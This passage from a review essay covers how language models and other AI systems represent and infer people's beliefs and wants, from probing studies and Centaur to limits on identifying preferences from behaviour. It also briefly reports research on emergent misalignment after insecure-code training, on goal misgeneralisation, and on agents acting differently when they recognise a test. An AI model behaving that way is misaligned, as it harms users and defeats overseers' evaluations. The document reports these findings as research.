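λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. In ordinary regression λ is zero, so a direction in which the activations hardly vary can get a very large weight even if its covariance with the target is tiny. So the Mess3 network does use its beliefs, but the most accurate probe had found a low-variance copy of them that has almost no effect on the output.

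Emneby and colleagues found the same problem in Llama-2-7B, a language model released in 2023, when they probed for people's birth years. Replacing one person's value with another's along the ordinary probe's direction left the error unchanged, while doing so along the ridge probe's direction roughly halved it.

Accurate predictions don't show how a network makes them either. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave 12 language models sequences from 75 hidden Markov models. The predictions generally approached the Bayesian optimum as the sequences grew longer, but no single algorithm accounted for them. The researchers also trained a small transformer on one process, and it weighted the last few observations without updating a belief step by step. This could work well in the lamp example, because knowing where the tenant was many hours ago barely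 helps predict the next check. In the language models, some information that probes found in early layers had no effect on later layers.

For this reason, *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) sets a higher standard. Hidden states proposed for a network must predict its transitions on new sequences, and changing one must have the specific predicted effect. The method also compares the trained network with an untrained one, since a probe can sometimes extract information from random activations. Few candidates in large models have passed tests of this kind so far. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for triangles and similar shapes that might represent beliefs. Of 13 candidates examined in detail, only one was supported by both prediction and intervention tests.

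### Hidden states and minds

A network that represents a hidden state of its data doesn't necessarily represent a mind. If the tenant were replaced with a loose wire that is either connected or not, and all the probabilities stayed the same, the sequences would be the same and a network trained on them would learn the same thing. The states of Mess3 and Jerpelea's eight directions don't have beliefs or desires, and in text the hidden state could be a topic, a style or a position in a rhyme scheme.

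An agent model needs separate variables for beliefs and preferences. In the café example, training pushes a network to separate the two only if the data include events after which they lead to different actions, such as the appearance of a sign that A is open. To show that a network separates them, a researcher would have to find separate representations of the belief and the preference, change one, and check that the predicted actions shift as they would under inverse planning.

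Kamel and colleagues' poker data would suit such a test. Each simulated player had its own bluffing frequency, readiness to call and estimate of its chance of winning. These were not in the text, so an ideal predictor of the next bet would have to infer them. The researchers probed for the cards and the odds, but not for the players' tendencies.

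## How well language models track what people believe and want

A language model will predict the second half of a letter better if it can infer from the first half what the writer believes and wants. Andreas (2022) proposed in *Language Models as Agent Models* that language models learn to do this. On this view, a model sometimes forms rough, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author and the people it mentions. These representations shape the text the model generates, much as a writer's beliefs and aims shape what they write.

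One of Andreas's examples is a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Few people have ever written this, and rutabagas are presumably not sentient. To continue the sentence plausibly, a model has to predict what else someone who thinks rutabagas are sentient would believe.

### An encyclopedia by authors who disagree

Andreas demonstrated the idea with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A, another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article consists of ten statements that its single author believes. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 of these articles, with no labels showing who wrote which.

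The encyclopedia as a whole is inconsistent, but each article contains evidence about its author. Suppose the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. If an article's first five statements all come from A, an author who believes only A is 32 times as likely to have written them as one who believes everything, because the second author would have had to draw from A five times in a row. After five statements, an ideal observer could identify the type of author about 98 per cent of the time. A linear probe of the network's activations at the fifth token was also right 98 per cent of the time. When Andreas started the network from its average activations for A articles, it produced A statements 89 per cent of the time, so it was using this information as well as storing it.

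Andreas describes a similar result from real text. Radford et al. (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in the network predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92 per cent accuracy, and fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

Neither network had to distinguish beliefs from desires. The encyclopedia's authors have beliefs but no desires, and the review unit would presumably respond the same way to a delighted customer and to someone the seller had paid to sound delighted. Andreas suggests that the two can be told apart inside an agent because beliefs carry a lot of information about what the agent has observed, while desires are independent of those observations but carry a lot of information about what the agent does.

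### From writers to personas

AI companies have since applied the idea to their own assistants. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argue that predicting text teaches a language model to simulate many characters, or personas. Further training, called post-training, then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, before any post-training, the start of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. In the model's continuation, David writes a lukewarm reference.

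Marks and colleagues treat each example in post-training as evidence about the assistant's character. Suppose a malicious programmer deliberately writes a security flaw into half of their programs, and an honest one does so by accident in one program out of a hundred. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by 50. If the user asked for a flawed program, both programmers would supply one, and the odds would stay the same.

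The results of several experiments fit this calculation, although training does not carry it out explicitly. After researchers trained language models to write insecure code, the models expressed a desire to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Training on the same programs did not have this effect when the user in the prompts asked for insecure code.

Marks and colleagues also review evidence from models' internal activations. Wang et al. (2025) found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that grew stronger after training of this kind. In ordinary text, the same pattern responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the model misbehave more, and weakening it made the model misbehave less. Lu et al. (2025) found a direction in the activations that distinguishes the assistant. This direction already existed before post-training, when it seemed to represent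 helpful people.

These interventions are good evidence that models use representations of character traits learned by predicting text about people and fictional characters. But traits such as malice are much coarser than a particular belief or want. Marks and colleagues also acknowledge that representations left over from the first stage of training may be easier to interpret than ones formed later, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

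The theory is also hard to refute. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a character about whom it had contradictory information. If any behaviour unlike a person's can count as a failed portrayal, few observations will count against the theory. In a shorter article on the persona selection model, Anthropic is confident that personas are an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure how complete the explanation is or whether it will still hold as post-training becomes longer and more intensive.

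Post-training can also make a model worse at predicting people. Wagner and Abend give the example of a biased coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. A model that imitates reports of the flips should output "heads" 60 per cent of the time, but a model rewarded for correct guesses should output it every time. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) cites a study in which post-training made language models from several families behave less like people.

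### How a model looks up a character's belief

The most detailed evidence on how language models track beliefs comes from very simple stories. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) examined how Llama-3-70B, released in 2024, answers questions about what the characters in such stories believe. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and the researchers ask what Bob believes the cup contains. The right answer is "coffee" if Bob could see Carla and "unknown" if he couldn't.

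The model first labels each character, container and drink by whether it came first or second in the story. At the word for each drink, it stores the drink's label with the labels of the character and the container. To answer a question about Carla and the cup, the model uses their labels to find the label of the matching drink. It then uses that label to find the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these steps a lookback.

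The researchers tested this account by copying activations from one story into another. In the first story, the drinks were beer and then coffee, and the right answer was "coffee". In the second, the right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the model's activations at the end of the second story's question into the same place in the first. When they copied activations after layer 56, the model's answer changed to "tea". When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, it changed to "beer", which was wrong for both stories. At those layers, the activations contained the label "first drink" rather than the word "tea", so the model answered with the first drink in the first story.

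The researchers ran each experiment on 80 pairs of stories. In one experiment, they added sentences saying who could see whom. They then replaced the model's activations for these sentences with activations from a version in which one character could see the other's actions. In layers 10 to 23, this changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink. The model seems to use these sentences to attribute knowledge of one character's actions to the other.

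Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in a larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, and a smaller one, Qwen2.5-14B. They also found preliminary signs of it in BigToM, a collection of stories that includes false beliefs, although the model stored the labels along different directions in its activations there. The mechanism doesn't guarantee correct answers in harder stories. With three characters and three containers, all the models they tested did well when no character could see any other, but none was consistently right when some characters could see others.

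This is strong evidence that a language model can keep a record of what each character knows and use it to answer questions, but the ability is modest. The researchers analysed only stories that the models answered correctly, and they told the models to say "unknown" when a character was unaware of something. Most of the procedure would work equally well for remembering which book is on which shelf. The part most specific to minds is the step that adds Carla's action to Bob's record only if Bob could see it.

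### False beliefs and familiar stories

Psychologists usually test whether people understand false belief with a story about Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Someone who understands that Sally's belief is now out of date will expect her to look in the basket.

A language model could give the right answer without representing Sally's belief, since a rule such as "people look where they left things" predicts the same answer. The diner's observer faced the same problem when every menu listed the meatless dish second. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher has to change the story. If the box and basket are glass, or Anne phones Sally about the move, Sally should go to the box, but the rule still predicts the basket.

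Prakash and colleagues cite 2024 studies in which language models solved some tests of this kind, and studies from 2023 to 2025 that exposed failures. Scores from that period are weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 perform. But familiar wording can still mislead fairly recent models. In February 2026, Marks and colleagues wrote that even language models with advanced abilities in other areas sometimes give bizarre answers to altered versions of well-known riddles.

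Many researchers now doubt that the classic Sally and Anne test is worth repeating. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ToM4AI 2026*, report on a workshop in Singapore that January whose organisers held a competition for problems that go beyond it. One speaker, the psychologist Geoffrey Bird, urged the field to abandon inadequate tests and argued that the core of theory of mind is working out how a particular person's traits carry over from one situation to another. Another, the computer scientist Maarten Sap, said that current language models have critical gaps in what they infer about individuals, relationships and cultures.

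### Predicting ten million choices

Besides testing language models on stories about characters, researchers can train them on what real people did. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected data from 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. They wrote out each person's session in plain English, including the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices and called the resulting model Centaur.

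The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. They compared Centaur with the original Llama and with cognitive models that psychologists had built to explain particular kinds of decision. They also tested all three on experiments that weren't in the training data. The table gives the average log loss in bits per response, converted from the natural logarithms in the original results.

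| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| A choice among three options instead of two | 0.61 | 0.89 | 1.41 |
| Logical reasoning | 2.38 | 2.77 | none |

For new participants, Centaur's loss is equivalent to giving each actual choice a probability of 0.64, compared with 0.57 for the cognitive models. Centaur did better than these models in all but one experiment.

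The comparison with cognitive models somewhat favours Centaur. Psychologists normally fit a cognitive model to each person separately, but Binz and colleagues used one set of parameter values for everybody. Centaur could still adjust to each person by reading their earlier choices, as a Bayesian would when inferring someone's habits and preferences.

Centaur was also better at predicting people than artificial agents. In one study, participants played economic games and guessed the moves of either a person or an artificial agent whose behaviour had similar statistics. Centaur predicted the human moves correctly 64 per cent of the time and the artificial ones 35 per cent of the time, and the participants had shown the same pattern. This suggests that Centaur had learned something specific to human strategies, although it is unclear what.

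### Whether Centaur uses the task or a shortcut

Some researchers suspect that Centaur relies on patterns in the choices themselves. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from four tasks, and Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did. When they removed everything except the sequence of earlier choices, it still beat the cognitive models on two of the four. But removing information made Centaur's predictions worse on every task, so it had been using some of that information.

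Liu and Ding also replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time, and Centaur still predicted the choices people had actually made. They count this as a failure to understand instructions. But the transcripts showed participants pressing other keys, which is evidence that they weren't following the order, so a good predictor of those participants shouldn't predict J every time.

Oh and Gobet carried out a broader test with 14 smaller models, which they trained on the same data as Centaur. In more than two dozen experiments, they replaced the details of what participants had seen and what had happened to them with generic wording, but kept the layout and the earlier choices. This destroyed about 76 per cent of the information the models had learned and pushed their predictions below chance, whereas a model that relied only on earlier choices would have lost nothing. Liu and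 Ding's results are compatible with this, because removing the instructions still left the rewards and other details from which a model could often work out the task.

Oh and Gobet also found that such training helps less on unfamiliar experiments. All 14 trained models predicted new participants in familiar experiments better than any untrained model did, but only three beat the best untrained model on 18 unfamiliar experiments. Larger models had a clear advantage on the unfamiliar experiments but almost none on the familiar ones, where a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match one with 70 billion.

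A model may also predict each choice well without being able to behave like the person. Suppose someone chooses the left-hand option 50 times, then switches to the right-hand option for 50 more once the left stops being rewarded. The rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but if it is used to generate the choices, it will never switch.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested for this weakness by letting Centaur play through whole experiments on its own. In a task where the better option changed halfway, Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all. The original Llama adapted more convincingly, even though it was worse at predicting single choices. This task used a simulated learner as the standard of comparison, so the result is stronger evidence about Centaur's ability to respond to rewards than about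 people.

In a second task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur didn't show this difference. Binz and colleagues had run the same task and reported that Centaur explored about as much as people did and earned a similar number of points. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since a player can match people's average score without changing strategy when the number of remaining choices changes. But a planner would adjust to what it could still gain, so Centaur's failure to do this counts against the idea that it had learned a good model of a planner.

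### Prediction and explanation

Other critics object that even perfect predictions wouldn't explain anything. "The goal is not prediction," the cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan told The New York Times (2025). "The goal is understanding." *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur isn't subject to basic limits on human thought, and so behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. O'Grady (2025), in a news article for *Science*, reports complaints that it can recall too many digits and respond faster than any person could.

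Marcel Binz accepted part of the criticism. Asked whether the model pointed to a new theory of the mind, Binz told the newspaper that "Centaur doesn't really do that yet, at least not out of the box", but hopes that researchers will use it as a benchmark for new theories. Oh and Gobet take a similar view of their own models, which they say explain nothing about how people make a choice. Researchers can use a model like this to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable at all, and therefore how much a theory has left to explain.

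In one example from Binz and colleagues' paper, participants chose between two products, each rated by four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a possible explanation of the choices, which was that people count the favourable ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. This rule fit the choices less well than Centaur did, scoring 181.7 against Centaur's 72.5 on a measure where lower is better.

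The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer favourable ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. They therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, and the score improved to 71.7. The new model predicts about as well as Centaur and also shows how people weigh the experts' opinions. Centaur's predictions helped the researchers find this explanation, but the researchers put it into the model themselves.

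### Simulating particular people

Centaur learns about an individual only from their choices in one experiment, while an interview provides much more information. *The AI interviewer* describes work by Park et al., who interviewed more than 1,000 people and used a language model to simulate each one. The simulations matched their subjects' answers to a large social survey nearly as reliably as the subjects reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

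That is a sensible standard, because nobody can expect a simulation to be much more consistent with a person than the person is with themselves. But a simulation could do well on a survey without modeling how someone makes decisions. Opinions tend to go together, so a few from an interview can help predict many others. A harder test, in line with Bird's argument, would use what someone says about one part of their life to predict what they do in another.

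Systems in everyday use can get much simpler things wrong. In the workshop volume that Alon and colleagues edited, Kim, Islam and Goel describe SAMI, a program that has introduced students on an online course at Georgia Tech to classmates with similar interests. It has served more than 11,000 people. SAMI uses a language model to extract facts from students' introductions, and it might record that someone lives in Seoul when they were born there but work in Atlanta. Users often asked for corrections because the program had misunderstood them or their circumstances had changed.

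### From a belief to an action

The story of Sally and Anne tests only one combination of belief and want, because Sally always wants the marble. Suppose instead that Anne moves a wasp from the basket to the box while Sally is away, and Sally comes back needing something to carry her shoes in. If she wants to avoid the wasp, she will open the box, because she thinks the wasp is still in the basket. The rule that people look where they left things wrongly predicts the basket, but a model that keeps Sally's belief separate from her want should predict the box.

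Nobody has yet shown that a language model represents a person's beliefs and wants separately and uses both to predict what the person will do. Prakash and colleagues changed a label stored inside a model, which changed the belief the model attributed to a character. This is the clearest evidence that a model uses a representation of belief, but they didn't vary what the character wanted or ask what the character would do. The persona experiments changed behaviour by altering broad traits rather than particular beliefs or wants. Centaur predicts people's real actions, and its predictions depend on more than the order of earlier choices, but researchers haven't identified separate beliefs and wants inside it. Models could answer questions about familiar stories correctly, or simulate survey responses, by using regularities in what people write.

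A fuller test could extend the stories about Bob and Carla by adding a customer who asks Bob for coffee, and have the model predict which container Bob will pick up. If the model uses Bob's belief to predict his action, changing the stored label for what Bob thinks is in the cup should change which container he reaches for. Changing the customer's order to beer should change his choice of container again, but not the model's answers about his beliefs.

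## When different beliefs and wants predict the same behaviour

A model that keeps an agent's beliefs and wants separate can still attribute the wrong ones. Suppose a guest stirs a spoonful of white crystals from an unlabelled jar into a cup of coffee. The jar contains salt. The guest may know this and have an odd liking for salty coffee, or may have an ordinary liking for sweet coffee and mistakenly think the jar contains sugar.

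Suppose one guest in a thousand likes salty coffee and knows the jar holds salt, while one in fifty likes sweet coffee and would mistake the salt for sugar. The odds are then 20 to 1 in favour of a mistake. If both explanations give the spoonful a probability of 0.9, Bayes' rule leaves those odds unchanged when the guest adds it.

The first sip would probably show which explanation is right. Other explanations, like the diner's two motives for avoiding meat, predict the same behaviour for longer, and some make the same predictions about everything a person could ever do.

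### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave the observer every advantage. Their observer already knows the person's policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every possible situation, and only has to explain it. An explanation has two parts. The reward function R represents wants, giving each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and includes the person's biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. A pair fits the behaviour if

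p(R) = π

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces π. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any wants.

Observers usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't help here, because the following pairs also fit the behaviour, and all are about as simple as any pair can be except the one in the last row, which is about as simple as the intended pair.

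| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the guest |
|---|---|---|
| Always produces π | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and acts by reflex |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly what they do, in every situation |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Hates everything they do and always picks the worst option |
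| The intended planner, with rewards reversed before planning | The intended rewards, reversed | Wants the opposite of what we think and fails systematically to get it |

Any pair that fits contains enough information to calculate π, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each pair in the first three rows consists of that program and a few short instructions. The intended pair also has to specify where the person is irrational, and by how much. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Explaining this as a bias requires separating it from a real liking for chocolate.

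Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that the intended pair is longer than these alternatives. Their arguments for this are qualitative. One is that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. If the intended pair is 100 bits longer, the prior odds against it are 2^100 to 1, and no observation can change those odds, because the pairs make identical predictions.

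The argument for the pair in the last row doesn't depend on a conjecture, because reversing two signs takes only a few bits, which makes that pair about as long as the intended one. But a few bits can matter, since ten bits change the odds by a factor of about a thousand. Which pair is shorter also depends on the language used to write them. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the intended pair is a single symbol in some languages, and they assume a language in which operations such as reversing a sign have short programs. Their argument shows that simplicity gives no general reason to choose the intended pair, though some learners with a simplicity prior may still choose it.

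Modelling the diner as an agent still shortens the description of the diner's behaviour. The shortest program for that behaviour may contain a quantity that works like an aversion to meat, and the reflex planner can run the same program. The program's length doesn't determine which part of it to call a want.

### Adding assumptions about rationality

One way to narrow the possibilities is to assume that people mostly do what serves their wants. The softmax rule used in inverse planning builds in this assumption, which excludes both the reflex planner and the planner that picks the worst option. But the rule still allows a reward function that only restates the behaviour. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods for inferring wants from choices, Rawat and Rust (2026) point out that a softmax planner reproduces the behaviour perfectly if the reward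 for each action is the logarithm of its observed probability.

An observer who infers an agent's wants and beliefs from its behaviour has to assume a lot, because there are far more unknowns than the behaviour can determine. In a problem with ten situations and three possible actions, a complete description of behaviour contains 20 independent numbers. Rawat and Rust count 321 unknowns in the agent's wants, its beliefs about what each action leads to, and its patience.

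A stronger assumption can make the answer unique. *General agents contain world models* (2025) cites a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, under which an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality behaves as if it had one particular set of beliefs and one utility function. To identify them, an observer needs to know the agent's preferences among all kinds of bets, including bets on what is in the jar. The agent must also be consistent, which people often aren't.

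If the assumption about rationality is wrong, the inferred wants can be wrong too, as with the passer-by who walked to café B out of habit. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) say it is practically impossible for a simple model to capture how human preferences lead to behaviour. They cite experiments in which inaccurate models of human choice led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and better models reduced those errors. These results support adding known biases to the planner, such as people's tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, but researchers have to decide which patterns count as biases.

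Armstrong and Mindermann considered other ways to make a simplicity prior work. Also penalising long running times doesn't help, because the degenerate pairs (those in the first three rows) can run about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes those pairs, but an observer could still divide the complexity between the two in other arbitrary ways. Treating human biases as good solutions to the problems our ancestors faced would provide a prior over planners, but only by assuming that people want roughly what evolution selected for.

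People still attribute wants and mistakes to each other all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what the two call "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. A learner trained on text could learn which motives people attribute to one another, but treating those attributions as correct would itself be a normative assumption.

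### Equivalent wants in a changed environment

Even if the observer knows the planner and the agent's beliefs, many reward functions can still fit. Computer scientists call the inference of rewards from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning, and say that the rewards are only partially identifiable. For a softmax planner, one can replace the reward r with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ h(s′) P(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

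without changing any choice. Here s is the current situation, a is the action, and the sum runs over every situation s′ that might come next. The discount factor γ is how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now, and h can assign any number to each situation. The formula moves rewards earlier or later without changing which actions are worth taking.

Suppose a walk through the park always ends with a coffee at a café. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a coffee worth 10 on arrival makes the walk worth 9 at the start. A person who gets 9 from the walk itself and nothing from the coffee would behave the same way. If the walk no longer leads to the café, the coffee lover will stay at home, but the person who enjoys the walk will still go.

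Some predictions hold whichever explanation is right. If a friend offers either person something worth 5 to stay at home, both will compare it with 9 and probably go for the walk. Rawat and Rust cite research showing that this is true of important classes of predictions about new policies.

The ambiguity matters when predicting how people would respond to a policy they have not experienced. Denmark has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past behaviour provides little direct evidence of what people would do under a lower tax. Gillingham et al. (2022, described by Rawat and Rust) therefore estimated people's preferences and used them to simulate other taxes. They predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. Such a forecast depends partly on the assumptions used to choose one set of preferences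 from those that fit the data.

### The medical AI

Bellot and colleagues show that predictions can remain uncertain even if the observer knows exactly what the agent wants. They consider an AI system that chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its world model. The observer sees the system's decisions, the circumstances and the results, including the utility Y, which lies between 0 and 1. The data include every possible decision. They also assume that the system is grounded, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in its original environment.

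Then someone intervenes to fix a variable Z at the value z, and the system knows this. In a context c, its preference gap between decisions d and d* is

Δ = E[Y | do(z, d), c] − E[Y | do(z, d*), c]

where E is the expected value according to the system's model, and "do" means setting something from outside instead of merely observing it. The system is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because some alternative is better in every internal model that fits the data. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one.

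Their first theorem states exactly when the observer can rule out d*. There must be another decision d for which L(d) − H(d*) > 0, where

L(d) = m_d q_d / (q_d + u_d)

H(d) = (m_d q_d + u_d) / (q_d + u_d)

All three quantities come from the data on cases in which the system took decision d. q_d is the share of those cases with context c and Z equal to z, and m_d is their average utility. u_d is the share in which Z had some other value, and for these cases the data don't show what would happen if someone set Z to z. L(d) is calculated by assuming that all these cases would turn out as badly as possible, and H(d*) by assuming that they would turn out as well as possible. If L(d) is still greater than H(d*), the system won't choose d*.

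In the example, the system chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for a disease that also depends on blood pressure, recorded as Z = 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, and the observer can't tell them apart. The system then has to treat patients who are taking a second drug that sets Z to 1. The table shows which treatments work for each type, first in the original environment and then according to two possible internal models, A and B.

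| Patient type | Usual Z | Original environment | Model A, Z set to 1 | Model B, Z set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| 2 | 0 | Treatment 1 | Neither | Treatment 0 |
| 3 | 0 | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| Success of treatment 0 | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Success of treatment 1 | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

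Both models fit the original data, however much the observer collects. They agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure the drug doesn't change, and disagree about the rest. The system will choose treatment 1 for patients on the second drug if it uses model A, and treatment 0 if it uses model B.

Other models also fit the data. Among the 40 per cent of patients whose Z was already 1, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. The data don't limit what the treatments would do for the other 60 per cent once the drug changes their Z, so treatment 1 could succeed in 40 to 100 per cent of all patients, and treatment 0 in 20 to 80 per cent. The worst-case preference gap is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 for treatment 1 over treatment 0, and 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 for treatment 0 over treatment 1. Since both are negative, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

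The observer could have ruled out treatment 0 if more than two thirds of patients had already had a Z of 1, with the same success rates among them.

Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions, which generally widens the range of possible behaviour.

| What the observer assumes | Treatment 1 over 0, worst case | Treatment 0 over 1, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| The system's model fits the original environment exactly | −0.40 | −0.80 |
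| Its probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It wants something else, which it achieves in at least 90% of real successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| What it wants may be unrelated to success | −1 | −1 |

If the system knows that the causes of Z have changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the past data. These are worst-case results, which treat every model that fits the data as possible. A Bayesian learner can still make a definite forecast because it has a prior over the models, but the forecast then depends heavily on that prior.

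### What narrows the possibilities

Watching the medical AI treat patients on the second drug would rule out model A or model B. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a general result of this kind. If an agent chooses optimally under a large enough set of interventions, its choices determine the causal model of everything that affects its utility. If its choices are slightly worse than optimal, they determine the model approximately, with an error that grows in proportion to the shortfall.

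In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) explains the idea behind the proof with another choice between treatments. Suppose an agent thinks one treatment cures half of all patients, and the other cures only patients with a hidden trait, though not necessarily all of them. An experimenter gradually raises the share of patients with the trait. If the agent switches treatments when the share reaches 62.5 per cent, it must think the second treatment cures 80 per cent of patients with the trait, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. Repeating this with other combinations of interventions reveals the rest of the agent's model.

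The proof assumes that the observer knows the agent's utility function, and that the agent's decision doesn't change the environmental variables its utility depends on. It also assumes that the agent chooses well under every intervention, so the recovered model is approximately true. A guest who keeps putting salt in coffee by mistake doesn't meet that condition. Levine notes that nobody can recover both goals and beliefs from behaviour without further assumptions.

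Each kind of evidence therefore requires holding something else fixed. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that servers want to win the game, and inferred from their choices how they thought serve direction affected their chances. Economists more often assume that people's beliefs are accurate and infer their wants. In the coffee example, they would conclude that the guest likes salt. If the observer knows the agent's beliefs and discount factor, and the agent plans by softmax, the observer can determine its rewards up to a constant by watching it in two sufficiently different environments. This would distinguish the coffee lover from the person who enjoys the walk.

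Speech is often the quickest way to tell ordinary explanations apart. A guest who asks for the sugar before picking up the jar has probably made a mistake. But a complete policy includes everything the guest would say, and the degenerate pairs fit those statements too, so speech helps only if the observer makes assumptions about why people say things.

An observer who knows how an agent works can distinguish between explanations that fit its actions equally well. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. Two opposite wants could explain the call. She may want to win, and think from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and think from his manner that he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, an observer could check whether it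 estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when those chances are high or low. The observer would still need to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that.

How developers trained an AI system is useful but inconclusive evidence of its goals. Levine cites experiments in which systems trained to maximise one reward pursued a different goal in new surroundings. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that methods for inferring goals usually assume that an agent's behaviour doesn't depend on how the observer collects the data, an assumption that can fail if the agent recognises a test.

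### Errors in prediction and errors in interpretation

Models A and B fit the same data but predict different choices for patients on the second drug. A Bayesian learner can express its uncertainty about which model is right in its forecast. If it considers the two equally probable and no others possible, it gives each treatment a 0.5 chance for the first such patient, then learns from the system's choice which model is right.

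Other differences never affect a forecast. Under the softmax rule, doubling every utility and halving the rationality parameter leaves every choice probability the same, so choices alone can't show whether someone has strong preferences but chooses carelessly, or has weaker preferences but chooses carefully. The sign-reversed pair also makes the same predictions as the intended pair in every situation, so scoring a learner by log loss does not favor either one.

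The difference still matters to anyone who wants to help. An assistant that accepted the intended explanation would try to help the guest get what they seem to want, while one that accepted the reversed explanation would try to stop them from getting it. Skalse and Abate make a similar distinction. The inferred preferences must be the person's real ones if the aim is to understand their motives, but not if the aim is to imitate the person.

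Behaviour can also leave open what an agent thinks of its own decisions. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can never conclude from behaviour alone that an AI system considers its decisions unfair, meaning that it expects a person would have fared differently as a member of another group. An observer can learn something about the system's beliefs about harm, but not everything. In the original environment, treatment 0 worked for 40 per cent of patients and treatment 1 for 60 per cent. If these two figures are all we know, a system that always chose treatment 1 might believe that it was harming nobody, or that 40 per cent of its patients would have recovered only with treatment 0.

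## Predicting agents who respond to the prediction

The medical AI and the guest with the coffee behave the same way whether or not anyone is trying to predict them, but many agents change what they do in response to predictions about them. A poker player tries to work out what an opponent expects and do something else, while the opponent tries to do the same. If depositors read a forecast that their bank may fail, they may rush to withdraw their money and cause the failure.

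### Beliefs about beliefs

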